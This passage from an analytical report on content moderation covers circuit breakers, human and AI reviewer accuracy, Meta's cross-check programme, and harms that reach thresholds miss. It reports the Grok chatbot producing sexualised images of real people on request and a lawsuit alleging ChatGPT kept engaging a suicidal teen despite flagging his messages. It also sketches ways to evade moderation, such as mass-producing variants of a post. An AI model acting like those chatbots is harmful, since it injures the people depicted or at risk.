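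The results also depend on how many stories the platform acts on, and the table assumes that it catches all of them. If it catches only one in five, and those are typical of the rest, the 55.6% reduction from removal after four hours shrinks to about 11%, and the 45.3% reduction from slowing shrinks to about 9%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues likewise concluded that the share of stories acted on is the main limit on both measures. Slowing may reach more stories, because a platform might be willing to slow a story on weaker evidence than it would need to remove it.

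They also tested a combination they considered realistic. The platform slowed 5% of stories after two hours and removed a fifth of those after four hours. It also used prompts that made people 10% less likely to share misinformation, and banned some repeat spreaders. Together these measures reduced posts by 53.3%, while the prompts alone reduced them by 26.4%. Very little of the combined reduction can have come from the circuit breaker, which affected only one story in 20.

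Each of these interventions applies to a whole story, whereas a reach trigger usually sends one post to review. Pausing a single post leaves everyone else free to make the same claim. Acting on the whole story avoids that problem, but search terms that match a false claim also match news reports and corrections about it. This difference probably matters more for AI-made posts, although the study didn't examine them separately. Someone with a text generator can easily produce a hundred versions of a paused post, each starting from zero views, so pausing one will achieve little unless the platform can recognise the versions as the same claim.

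Nobody has confirmed the results with an experiment on a real platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that such a test would be impractical because Twitter would have had to change its rules for millions of users. The model reproduced the actual total number of posts, which is evidence that it describes ordinary spread well, but not that people would respond to a slowdown as it predicts.

### A cap on engagement

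A supplement to *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a less encouraging simulation. It modelled anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook, with a circuit breaker that stopped each post at a fixed number of engagements unless a moderator approved it. With a limit of 100, engagement at the end of the simulation was 36% lower on pages and 22% lower in groups, but with a limit of 500 it was no lower. Broniatowski and colleagues doubted that the lower limit would be practical, since moderators would have to review every post that reached 100 engagements.

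The higher limit fails largely because of how the model generates popularity. At the start, half of the simulated pages average fewer than about 24 engagements per post, and only about 3% average more than 500. The model then draws each post's engagement from a Poisson distribution, whose values stay close to the page's average, so a page that averages 50 engagements will almost never produce a post with 500.

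Real pages produce such outliers, and reach triggers are meant to catch them. On the news pages that Goldstein and colleagues studied, posts averaged 896 engagements, but a small number passed 14,600. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against circuit breakers in general, but it does illustrate that a high trigger has no effect on a community that spreads misinformation through many moderately popular posts.

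### When people look elsewhere

Counting the views a removed post would have had can exaggerate the benefit of removing it, because people may watch or share something similar instead. Broniatowski and colleagues saw signs of this in Facebook data. After the company began removing more vaccine misinformation in November 2020, the number of posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to about half of what earlier trends predicted. Engagement with the remaining posts repeatedly returned to the predicted level, and in anti-vaccine groups it rose above that level by an average of 52%. The researchers' model matched these figures best when they assumed that people who lost access to some content looked for more of it in the remaining pages and groups.

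Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, estimated how much this kind of adaptation matters. They built a simulated social network based on Italian Twitter discussions of Covid vaccines and used it to compare two ways of evaluating a ban on the five most influential spreaders of low-quality content. In the retrospective evaluation, they ran the simulation without a ban and then deleted everything those five accounts had done after a certain day. In the live evaluation, they banned the accounts on that day and let the simulation continue, so that other users could share different posts in their place.

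This comparison covered 30 networks of 50,000 accounts and four methods of choosing whom to ban. For the better of the two effective methods, the retrospective estimate was that the ban would lower the share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points, but the live ban lowered it by only 5.9. Other users' resharing had cancelled about 21% of the expected benefit. The loss was about 12% for the other method.

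The experiment tested bans, so its percentages don't transfer directly to a delayed review or a circuit breaker. But the estimate by Goldstein and colleagues is retrospective in the same sense, because it assumes that removing a post changes nothing else. Their 21% may be accurate for the removed posts but overstate how much Facebook reduced engagement with rule-breaking content overall. The calculations of preventable views earlier in this section have the same weakness.

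### Facebook and the Hunter Biden story

The simulations measure how much bad content a slowdown stops, but they don't count the good content it delays. Facebook faced that problem in October 2020, about three weeks before the American presidential election, when the New York Post published a story about Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Facebook reduced the story's distribution while it waited for fact-checkers to investigate.

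Roberts (2020), in *Facebook’s new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*, described this as the first prominent use of a tool that Facebook had been testing for several months. Facebook called the tool a "viral content review system", and others called it a circuit breaker. Roberts welcomed it as a way to limit misinformation without deleting posts, and called the story "most likely fake."

In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the reporting had turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that the company shouldn't have demoted the story. He added that Meta no longer temporarily demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

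The case shows how hard it is to make this decision well when it matters. Outsiders could not quickly establish whether the story was true, and a journalist following the subject judged it probably false. A fact-check that depends on authenticating private documents may take weeks, and slowing a political story until the check is finished could keep it from many voters until it is too late to affect their votes.

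This is only one case, and people remember it because it went wrong so publicly. A Facebook spokesperson told Roberts that few people would notice most uses of the tool, and gave the example of an audio post suggesting that right-wing activists run over protesters with cars. The company didn't release figures on how often it slowed posts or how many of those posts turned out to be acceptable, so outsiders couldn't calculate an error rate.

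The tool also missed obvious candidates. Roberts pointed to four false election stories that were spreading at the same time, according to the New York Times. One of them, a baseless rant about a planned Democratic coup, had nearly 3 million views. The spokesperson didn't explain why the tool hadn't slowed them. Roberts suggested that Facebook had reasons to use the tool sparingly, since slowing popular posts reduces engagement and therefore advertising income, and Republicans had responded to the Biden decision by threatening to make the company easier to sue.

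### Which posts are worth holding

Holding a post for review does more harm if its audience won't wait. A recipe video held for three hours may lose almost nothing. Interest in news fades quickly. If engagement decays on the 13-hour timescale that fits the Facebook news pages, a post held for three hours loses about 21% of the engagement it had left, and one held for 21 hours loses 80%. A wildfire or flood warning can become useless within an hour.

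A pause takes the same share of views from a true news story as from a false one that would have spread in the same way. Suppose that the probability that a post breaks the rules is p, that each violating view does harm h, and that each view of an acceptable post does good g. If both kinds of posts lose the same number of views, pausing is worthwhile when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × g, which means when

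p > g / (g + h).

If a view of a rule-breaking post does nine times as much harm as a view of an acceptable post does good, the platform should pause posts that are more than 10% likely to break the rules. If only 1% of popular posts break the rules, pausing every popular post is worthwhile only if a view of a rule-breaking post does more than 99 times as much harm as a view of an acceptable one does good.

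This condition doesn't depend on the length of the pause, because a shorter pause reduces the damage from a mistaken pause and the harm prevented by a correct one in the same proportion. A short pause on every popular post is therefore not automatically a safe compromise. The condition is easier to meet when the audience for acceptable posts will wait, because those posts then lose few views and the platform can pause on weaker suspicion.

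Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, simulated a network where a prompt sometimes stopped people from sharing a post, whatever its quality. The prompt alone reduced the number of posts but didn't improve their average quality. When it also taught people to choose better posts, a small amount of prompting raised average quality, by more than a third in the most favourable case.

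A circuit breaker that trips on speed alone won't lower prevalence while posts are waiting for review, unless fast-spreading posts break the rules more often than others. It removes views of acceptable posts along with views of rule-breaking ones, so prevalence falls only once reviewers start telling them apart. This favours combining speed with some evidence about content, as Simpson and Conner proposed, though doing so gives up the legal advantage of a rule that ignores content.

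Truong and colleagues recommend a similar division for illegal content. Platforms would immediately remove only the obvious cases. They could make doubtful posts less visible while assessing them, which limits the spread without rushing the decision.

### Ofcom's proposal to hold suspected content

In June 2025 the British regulator Ofcom proposed a rule for this kind of hold, under which platforms should not recommend material that shows signs of being illegal until it has been reviewed. The hold would depend on those signs instead of how fast a post spreads, so it would never affect most popular posts. It would also start earlier than a reach trigger, keeping a suspicious post out of recommendations from the beginning instead of after 10,000 views. People could still come across the post in other ways.

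The summary of the proposal sets no time limit on the hold, so a lawful post could stay out of recommendations for as long as the backlog lasts. How much this matters depends on how strong the signs of illegality must be to trigger a hold. A classifier that flags any mention of a terrorist attack would keep much legitimate news out of people's feeds when they were looking for it.

Livestreams need different treatment because the harm may be happening while the reviewer watches. Under Ofcom's proposal, a user's report that someone in a livestream may be about to get hurt would alert the platform's moderators, and the platform would keep people on duty around the clock to respond. Even the 22-minute turnaround from Facebook's simulated queue could be too slow for a live attack.

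A year later, Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) finalised a related part of the package. It recommends that platforms prepare a protocol for sharp increases in illegal content or content harmful to children, and apply it during a crisis. It also recommends that some platforms have a dedicated channel for the police to contact them. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the United Kingdom, and says that ordinary moderation may not be enough then.

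Facebook's experience in January 2021 supports preparing in advance. The company's removals didn't change noticeably until six days after the Capitol riot, and by then the older posts had finished spreading. A protocol could save some of that time if it settles beforehand who may change the rules and how reviewers will move between queues.

The decision on recommendations came in November 2026 and seems narrower than the 2025 proposal, which referred to users in general. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the minister for online safety, told Parliament that the new measures would protect child users from suspected illegal content in recommender feeds while it is assessed. Murray mentions no such protection for adults, which suggests that Ofcom has limited the measure to children's feeds, at least for now.

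The measure is not yet in force. Murray laid the changes before Parliament on 16 November, starting a 40-day period in which either House can object. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later, in 2027 at the earliest.

Limiting the hold to children makes it easier to justify. Seeing illegal content probably harms children more than adults, so a weaker suspicion is enough to warrant a pause. A lawful post that the system wrongly holds can also still reach adults through their feeds, so the mistake harms the post's author less. But adults presumably account for most of the views of a typical viral post, and a suspected post could keep spreading among them while it waits for a reviewer.

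## How well people review, and what they add to machine checks

Holding a post for review only helps if the reviewer makes the right decision. The calculations so far mostly assume a reviewer who recognises every violation and never flags an acceptable post. Real reviewers make both kinds of mistake, and how much each matters depends heavily on which posts they see.

### How often a flag is right

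Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable items. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules, 100,000 items include 100 violations, and the reviewer flags 90 of them. The reviewer also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable items, so only about 2% of the flags are correct. If one item in twenty breaks the rules, about 49% of the flags are correct.

In general, if p is the base rate, c is the share of violations the reviewer catches and w is the share of acceptable items the reviewer wrongly flags,

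share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w).

| Base rate | Violations flagged per 100,000 items | Acceptable items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Better-chosen items make the flags more trustworthy even if the reviewer's judgement doesn't improve at all.

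The lowest base rate in the table is realistic for some kinds of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11% in late 2025, or about one view in a thousand. But the same figure implies that a 5% rate of wrongful flags is far too high for an ordinary mix of posts. Reviewers label the samples used for the estimate, so if they had flagged 5% of acceptable views, Meta would have reported a prevalence above 5%. An error rate of 5% is more plausible in a queue of borderline posts, which are harder to judge.

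A reach trigger doesn't necessarily raise the base rate. In the earlier Pareto example, the rate among popular items could be well above or well below the overall rate. Adding a classifier score raises the base rate if the classifier flags a larger share of violations than of acceptable posts.

Suppose 100,000 posts pass a reach trigger and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier flags 80 of those 100, along with 1.5% of the acceptable posts. Reviewers who see only the flagged posts check about 1,580, of which one in twenty is a violation. They correctly flag 72 posts and wrongly flag 75. Checking all 100,000 would catch 90 violations, but it would also produce 4,995 wrongful flags and take 63 times the work. Reviewers never see the 20 violations the classifier missed, which is a reason to use its score to order the queue instead of excluding posts from it.

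This example is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier's mistakes are no harder for reviewers to judge than other posts. Posts that a classifier wrongly flags, such as a news report that quotes a threat, often confuse people too. If reviewers also wrongly flag 20% of these posts, they make about 300 wrongful flags, and only 19% of their flags are right.

### Attention, deference and overload

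The base rate can also affect how carefully people look. At the 2021 pace of about 133 items a day, a Meta reviewer would see a violation every seven or eight working days if one item in a thousand broke the rules, but six or seven a day if one in twenty did. People who rarely find what they are searching for tend to miss more of it, so the reviewer with the one-in-a-thousand queue would probably catch fewer than 90% of violations. A platform can counter this by mixing in posts whose correct answer it already knows, which also lets it measure how many violations each reviewer misses.

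The same kind of post also seems to get different decisions depending on how a company trains reviewers and organizes their work, though the evidence is indirect. Meta's estimate for nudity on Instagram had been 0.06% to 0.07% one quarter earlier, and the company attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If the new labels are correct, reviewers had been missing about a third of the violations in the samples.

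When a machine has already flagged a post, a reviewer may simply agree. If reviewers accepted the classifier's verdict on a fifth of the 1,580 flagged posts in the earlier example without really looking, they would catch 74 violations instead of 72, but their wrongful flags would rise from 75 to 360. The share of their flags that were right would fall from 49% to 17%. Hiding the machine's verdict until the reviewer has decided would avoid this, though the reviewer could still guess why the post is in the queue.

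Reviewers don't always defer to an earlier decision. In early 2022, some of Meta's reviewers rechecked posts that software or a first reviewer had marked as violations and reversed 70 to 80% of those decisions, according to the Oversight Board. But the recheck was meant to catch wrongful removals, and Meta's software had chosen the posts partly because the first decision was likely to be wrong. Reviewers might disagree much less often in a queue where they expect the machine to be right.

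Too much work can turn review into a formality. Blackwell's *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes outsourced moderators who judge hundreds of posts a day, often in seconds, while memorising complex policies that keep changing. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes a similar problem among people who check AI output inside companies. An employee can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work, and now the reviewer does more than 80%. Some reviewers cope by letting things through. If they burn out and leave, their work may pass to more junior colleagues, who are more likely to trust what the AI wrote.

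Tate and Yang base this on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so they describe how overload happens but don't measure how many errors it causes. Their account is still the most direct evidence here about AI output, and it supports reviewing fewer items more carefully. A team that checks a tenth as many items can spend ten times as long on each, provided its employer doesn't shrink the team.

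Platforms can also use the spare time to have several people check the same post. Meta's Dynamic Multi Review system can send a post back for further reviews until a majority agrees. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, the number of reviews depends on factors such as how fast a post is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could do.

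If three reviewers each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of acceptable posts, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote catches 97% of violations and wrongly flags 0.7% of acceptable posts. If one post in twenty is a violation, 88% of the majority's flags are correct, compared with 49% of a single reviewer's. This takes a little over two reviews per post on average, because a third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree. Real reviewers share the same training and the same unclear rules, so they tend to make the same mistakes and a vote will help less. Voting is also much more practical for the few posts that get a large audience than for every post.

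### Meta's move to AI reviewers

Having people check popular posts makes less sense if machines already do it better. In 2025 Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. It was also using them to remove posts from review queues when it was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. That should raise the share of violations among the posts left for people.

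The larger change came in March 2026, when Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies that supply moderators, such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI was handling about half of the review work, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The 90% refers to review tasks rather than staff, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the plan covers only some types of content. The Financial Times expected savings of billions a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models do better work.

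Meta's main evidence comes from its latest tests, in which its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) also describes a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation that caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.

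If "mistakes" means wrongful flags, applying the averages to the earlier example raises the share of violations caught from 90% to 99% and lowers the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged from 5% to 4.35%. With one violation in twenty posts, about 55% of flags are right, up from 49%. With one in a thousand, still only about 2% are right. So an AI reviewer can be better than a person and still be wrong about most of what it flags, if the platform gives it a queue with few violations.

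Employees give a much worse account. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that several told the Guardian in November that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some of the remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake fixed.

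Both accounts could be true. If AI made 20% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that used to produce 90% of the errors, and 50% more in all the others, total errors would still fall by 13%. Meta has not published the breakdown by language that would settle this, and the employees' complaints don't include error rates. Meta's average is better evidence about the typical decision, but the employees are more likely to notice where the system fails badly.

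Harrison Dupré mentions Futurism's finding that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse after users reported them. The finding doesn't show whether a person or a machine made those decisions, so it is a criticism of Meta's moderation as a whole.

### Where people still help

A human check can be worth adding even if the person is less accurate than the machine. Suppose a machine misses 10 of 100 violations and a person working alone would miss 20. If their errors are unrelated, the person would catch eight of the machine's ten misses. If the person misses everything the machine does, the second check catches none of them. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which Meta's comparison of machines with people doesn't measure.

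Human reviewers and machine checks may miss some of the same problems. Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, and a model trained this way may learn the reviewers' blind spots along with their skill.

People also provide the standard for judging the machines. Meta compares each new model with its most experienced reviewers and says it deploys the model only if it consistently beats the existing system. But the company has begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. If similar models both remove violations and estimate how many are left, any type of violation they all miss will also be missing from the statistics. Regular human checks of a random sample would guard against this, provided the sample included posts that no trigger or classifier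 had selected.

People in the field most often mention context as the advantage of human reviewers. In Blackwell's workshops, 33 moderation professionals agreed that good moderation takes account of context and that someone must be accountable for it. Many of them work in the profession that AI threatens, and the workshops didn't test whether people use context better than current models. A reviewer with ten seconds can't use much context. Meta says its new systems understand slang, emojis and regional code words better than its older ones.

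Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, and the previous ones covered about 80 languages. Coverage only means that the system can process a post, but the employees' complaint is about how well it judges one. A sensible test would compare AI with fluent human reviewers in each language separately. For a language with few reviewers, mediocre AI review may still be better than waiting a week for someone who can read the post.

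Accountability has less to do with accuracy than with who is responsible for a decision. Tate and Yang point out that the law treats AI tools as property, so responsibility falls on people or organisations. This justifies making somebody answerable for how the system works, but it doesn't require a person to look at each post. A reviewer who approves thousands of decisions without time to read them adds little beyond a name on the record.

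The case for human review is strongest in appeals, where a user has already given a reason to think the first decision was wrong. At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that settles disputes between users and platforms under European law, had made over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, and more than three-quarters went against the platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Users choose which cases to bring, so this is weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong overall.

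Meta estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items. The estimate also doesn't show what share of removals are wrong, which a user whose post was removed would want to know. In late 2025 a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

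Appeals are too slow to preserve a post's reach. Appeals Centre Europe takes a few weeks on average to decide, and a typical post gets nearly all its views before then. An appeal can still restore someone's account, but for a popular post, the platform needs to get a second opinion before removing it.

### Cross-check

Meta's *cross-check* programme, which dates from 2013, provides that second opinion by giving some posts extra human review after software or a first reviewer has found a violation. Reach matters for wrongful removals too, since wrongly removing a post with a million readers affects far more people than wrongly removing one with ten.

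When the Oversight Board examined Meta's cross-check system in 2022, posts could enter it in two ways. The first depended on who had posted. Meta kept lists of accounts whose posts it would not remove without extra review. In October 2021, these lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, including politicians, publishers, valuable advertisers and human rights defenders. A regional team looked at the post first. If it agreed that the post broke the rules, a more specialised team checked again, and a difficult case could go up to senior executives. A post could get up to five reviews in all.

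If any reviewer found the post acceptable, the process ended and the post stayed up. This rule prevents wrongful removals, but unlike a majority vote, it makes a violating post more likely to stay up with each added stage. If each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of violations, 19% of violating posts stay up after two extra reviews and 34% after four.

The second way was open to posts by anyone. Software called the cross-check ranker chose posts by their predicted reach, the sensitivity of the topic, the severity of the penalty, the chance that the first decision was wrong and the sensitivity of the account. But the regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts first. If nobody got to an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. When reviewers did get to these posts, they reversed 70 to 80% of the decisions, so many of the posts they didn't reach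 in time were probably acceptable.

In both cases the post stayed fully visible while it waited for review. For listed accounts the average wait was more than five days, rising to about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. If engagement follows the 13-hour timescale that fits the Facebook news pages, a post has had more than 99.9% of its engagement after five days, so removing it then prevents almost none. In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for over a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

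Leaving everything visible during review was also too blunt a rule. Reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the listed accounts' flagged posts, depending on the period. By the earlier test for pausing a post, if reviewers clear 90%, hiding posts during review is worthwhile only when a view of a violating post does more than nine times as much harm as a view of an acceptable one does good. If they clear 30%, hiding posts is worthwhile even when the harm is half as large as the good. The Board recommended hiding or removing severe violations during the extra review, however famous the account.

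The Oversight Board's broader criticism was that cross-check served Meta's business more than human rights. Business partners and government leaders had a clear route onto the lists, while journalists and campaigners did not. Listed accounts were guaranteed reviewers who could apply exceptions, such as for newsworthy posts, but ordinary users rarely got such reviewers. The programme slowed enforcement against powerful people, and Meta could not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its normal ones.

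Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations fully and 15 in part. It rejected five, including a proposal to mark protected accounts publicly, and was still assessing one. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review and would clear the backlog.

Meta soon cut its list of accounts exempt from some enforcement by more than half, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* reports that Meta had also cleared the backlog, and that 90% of cross-check jobs created in the first half of 2023 took 96% less time than before. A 96% reduction would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours, early enough to prevent most of a typical post's remaining views.

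In March 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board how it could extend cross-check to more users. Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that one result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review. Meta's published criteria for that system cover a post's audience and potential harm but not who posted it, so it could spread second opinions more fairly than cross-check's lists did. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* credits Meta with addressing the bias in cross-check. Meta rejected five recommendations, including one to publish how many views violating posts get while they wait for review, so outsiders can't easily check how much harm the remaining delays cause.

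## Harms that a reach threshold misses

Even a perfect reviewer can't act on an output that never enters the queue. A reach threshold misses harmful outputs in three situations: when an output harms only one or a few people, when many outputs each stay below the threshold but together reach a large audience, and when the audience gathers somewhere the platform can't count it.

### Conversations with one reader

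A chatbot's reply normally has one reader, so a reach threshold would not send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so that is about a million people a week.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the suit counts 377 messages that the system flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports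 that the complaint also argues OpenAI could have sent messages to human reviewers. OpenAI denies liability and says ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025).

If the complaint's figures are right, the software detected the danger but no effective response followed. A rule that considers each message separately can easily miss such a case, because 377 flags from the same user are much stronger evidence of danger than one uncertain flag.

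Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week over a wider range of alleged violations.

OpenAI mainly relies on automatic checks during conversations. In September 2025 it said it was beginning to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). The following month it estimated that its latest changes had cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. On deliberately difficult conversations, the new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI made these measurements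 itself, and the standard behind them is somewhat uncertain because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

Human review of these conversations, at ten minutes per user and a million users a week, would take about 4,400 full-time reviewers if software picked exactly the right users. If the software instead caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 7.9 million people a week, 88% of them by mistake, and the work would take 33,000 reviewers. The mistaken flags would also intrude on users' privacy, and eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* raises privacy as an objection to having trained moderators read chats. Reserving human review for users with repeated, high-confidence flags would reduce both the workload and the intrusion, but would miss people who mention their plans only once.

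### Sexual images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, can post images publicly on X when a user asks for them. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, many users asked it to undress or sexualise photographs of real people. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women.

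A reach trigger could have stopped the most popular of these images from spreading further, but it would have done little for a woman whose image got 50 views, especially if her colleagues were among the viewers. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and found that 85.9% of the confirmed cases targeted a single person. Their software classed almost a quarter of the targets as private individuals, although it often confused them with people who post content for a living.

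Checking these images before Grok posted them was feasible. At 30 seconds per image, about 510 reviewers on shift each day could have checked all 4.4 million. Machine screening can greatly reduce the number of reviewers needed when most requests are harmless. Fontana and colleagues ran an openly available model, Qwen3.5, on 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. It flagged 2,643, or 5.3%, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of those. At January's volume, reviewing 5.3% of images would take 27 people a day, though the model would have flagged a far larger share during that month's surge.

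X instead chose technical restrictions, and in mid-January it announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, DW reports. All the conversations in the study date from after that announcement, and about 3% of those with images still ended in a sexualised image of a real person. The study has no comparable data from before the restrictions, so it doesn't show how much they helped. Ofcom had opened an investigation into X two days before the announcement, and in October 2026 it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

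Some of these requests are hard for a filter to recognise because each step looks minor. A user may ask Grok to shorten a hem, change a pose or copy an outfit from a second picture. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photograph, before publication. Neither software nor a reviewer can determine whether the person in the photograph has consented. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, the user claimed to be that person, but nobody could verify the claim.

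### Fraud against one person

Suppose a scammer uses a language model to write to 1,000 pensioners, mentioning each one's name and bank, and ten of them lose £5,000 each, or £50,000 in total. Each message has one reader. Even if a platform recognised all the messages as the same fraud and added up their audiences, the total would be 1,000 views, too few to trigger review at a 10,000-view threshold.

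The company that runs the language model is more likely to notice. One letter about a suspended bank account looks like ordinary business writing, but 1,000 of them from the same user, each with a different name, do not. The scammer can avoid this check by running an openly available model on their own computer. Then only the services that deliver the messages or transfer the money can intervene, and they see individual transactions rather than an audience.

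### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that fewer than 200 people watched live and that the video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it. The video would therefore never have reached a review threshold of 10,000 views.

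Before Facebook knew about the video, someone on the forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) says Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked over 1.2 million of them at upload and took down the other 300,000 after they had appeared. Facebook didn't publish how many views those 300,000 had. If they averaged only 100 each, they had 30 million views in total, 7,500 times the audience of the original, and no single copy needed to come near the trigger.

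Facebook blocked copies by comparing each new upload's *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, with the original's. But people filmed their screens, websites re-cut the footage, and a core group kept editing it to defeat detection. Rosen counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Facebook added audio matching to find versions that looked different but had the same soundtrack.

Reviewing severe content at any reach would have helped only if something had identified the broadcast as severe. Facebook's software had been trained on too few similar videos to recognise it, and Rosen worried that a more sensitive detector would overwhelm reviewers with streams of violent video games. Nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook sped up review of recently ended broadcasts only when users reported them for suicide, and the first report gave another reason. Rosen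 also rejected a delay on all live video, because there were millions of broadcasts a day and a delay would slow user reports.

### A thousand variants with 5,000 views each

Suppose someone uses AI to make 1,000 variants of a false health claim, and each gets 5,000 views. Together they have 5 million views, but a trigger of 10,000 views sends none of them to a reviewer.

Lowering the trigger would add a lot of review work. A trigger of 4,000 views would raise the share of English-language YouTube videos sent to review from 3.67% to about 6%, if the counts between 1,000 and 100,000 views follow the exponent of about 0.6 estimated earlier. The sender could then avoid review again by making 2,000 variants with 2,500 views each.

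The platform can instead group near-identical items into a *cluster* and add up their views. If all 1,000 variants spread at the same pace, the cluster reaches 10,000 views when each variant has ten. An instant decision could then prevent 99.8% of the 5 million views. With the hourly doubling and three-hour delay of the earlier example, the decision comes at 80,000 views, and 98.4% are still preventable. One reviewer makes a single decision for the whole cluster, and making more variants then helps the sender only if they differ enough to escape the grouping.

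The software will miss some variants. Facebook blocked at upload about 80% of the Christchurch copies it found. If the software groups 80% of the variants in this example, the other 200 still get a combined 1 million views, unless they resemble each other enough to form a second cluster.

Total views still limit the number of reviews, as long as each item belongs to only one cluster. Some clusters that pass the trigger will be popular jokes or greetings that thousands of people have copied, and reviewers will have to look at these and release them.

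A platform can also group requests by account. In the Grok study, 839 users made the 1,526 confirmed requests, and nine of those users made a fifth of them. If X had suspended each user after their first confirmed request, it would have prevented 687 of the requests (45%), assuming nobody returned with a new account. Grouping also matters when an AI agent makes many small payments, none of which looks important alone.

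### What mistaken matches cost

A *cryptographic hash* matches only an identical file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A *perceptual hash* gives similar images similar fingerprints, and the software reports a match when two fingerprints differ by less than a set amount. Raising that amount finds more variants but also matches more unrelated items.

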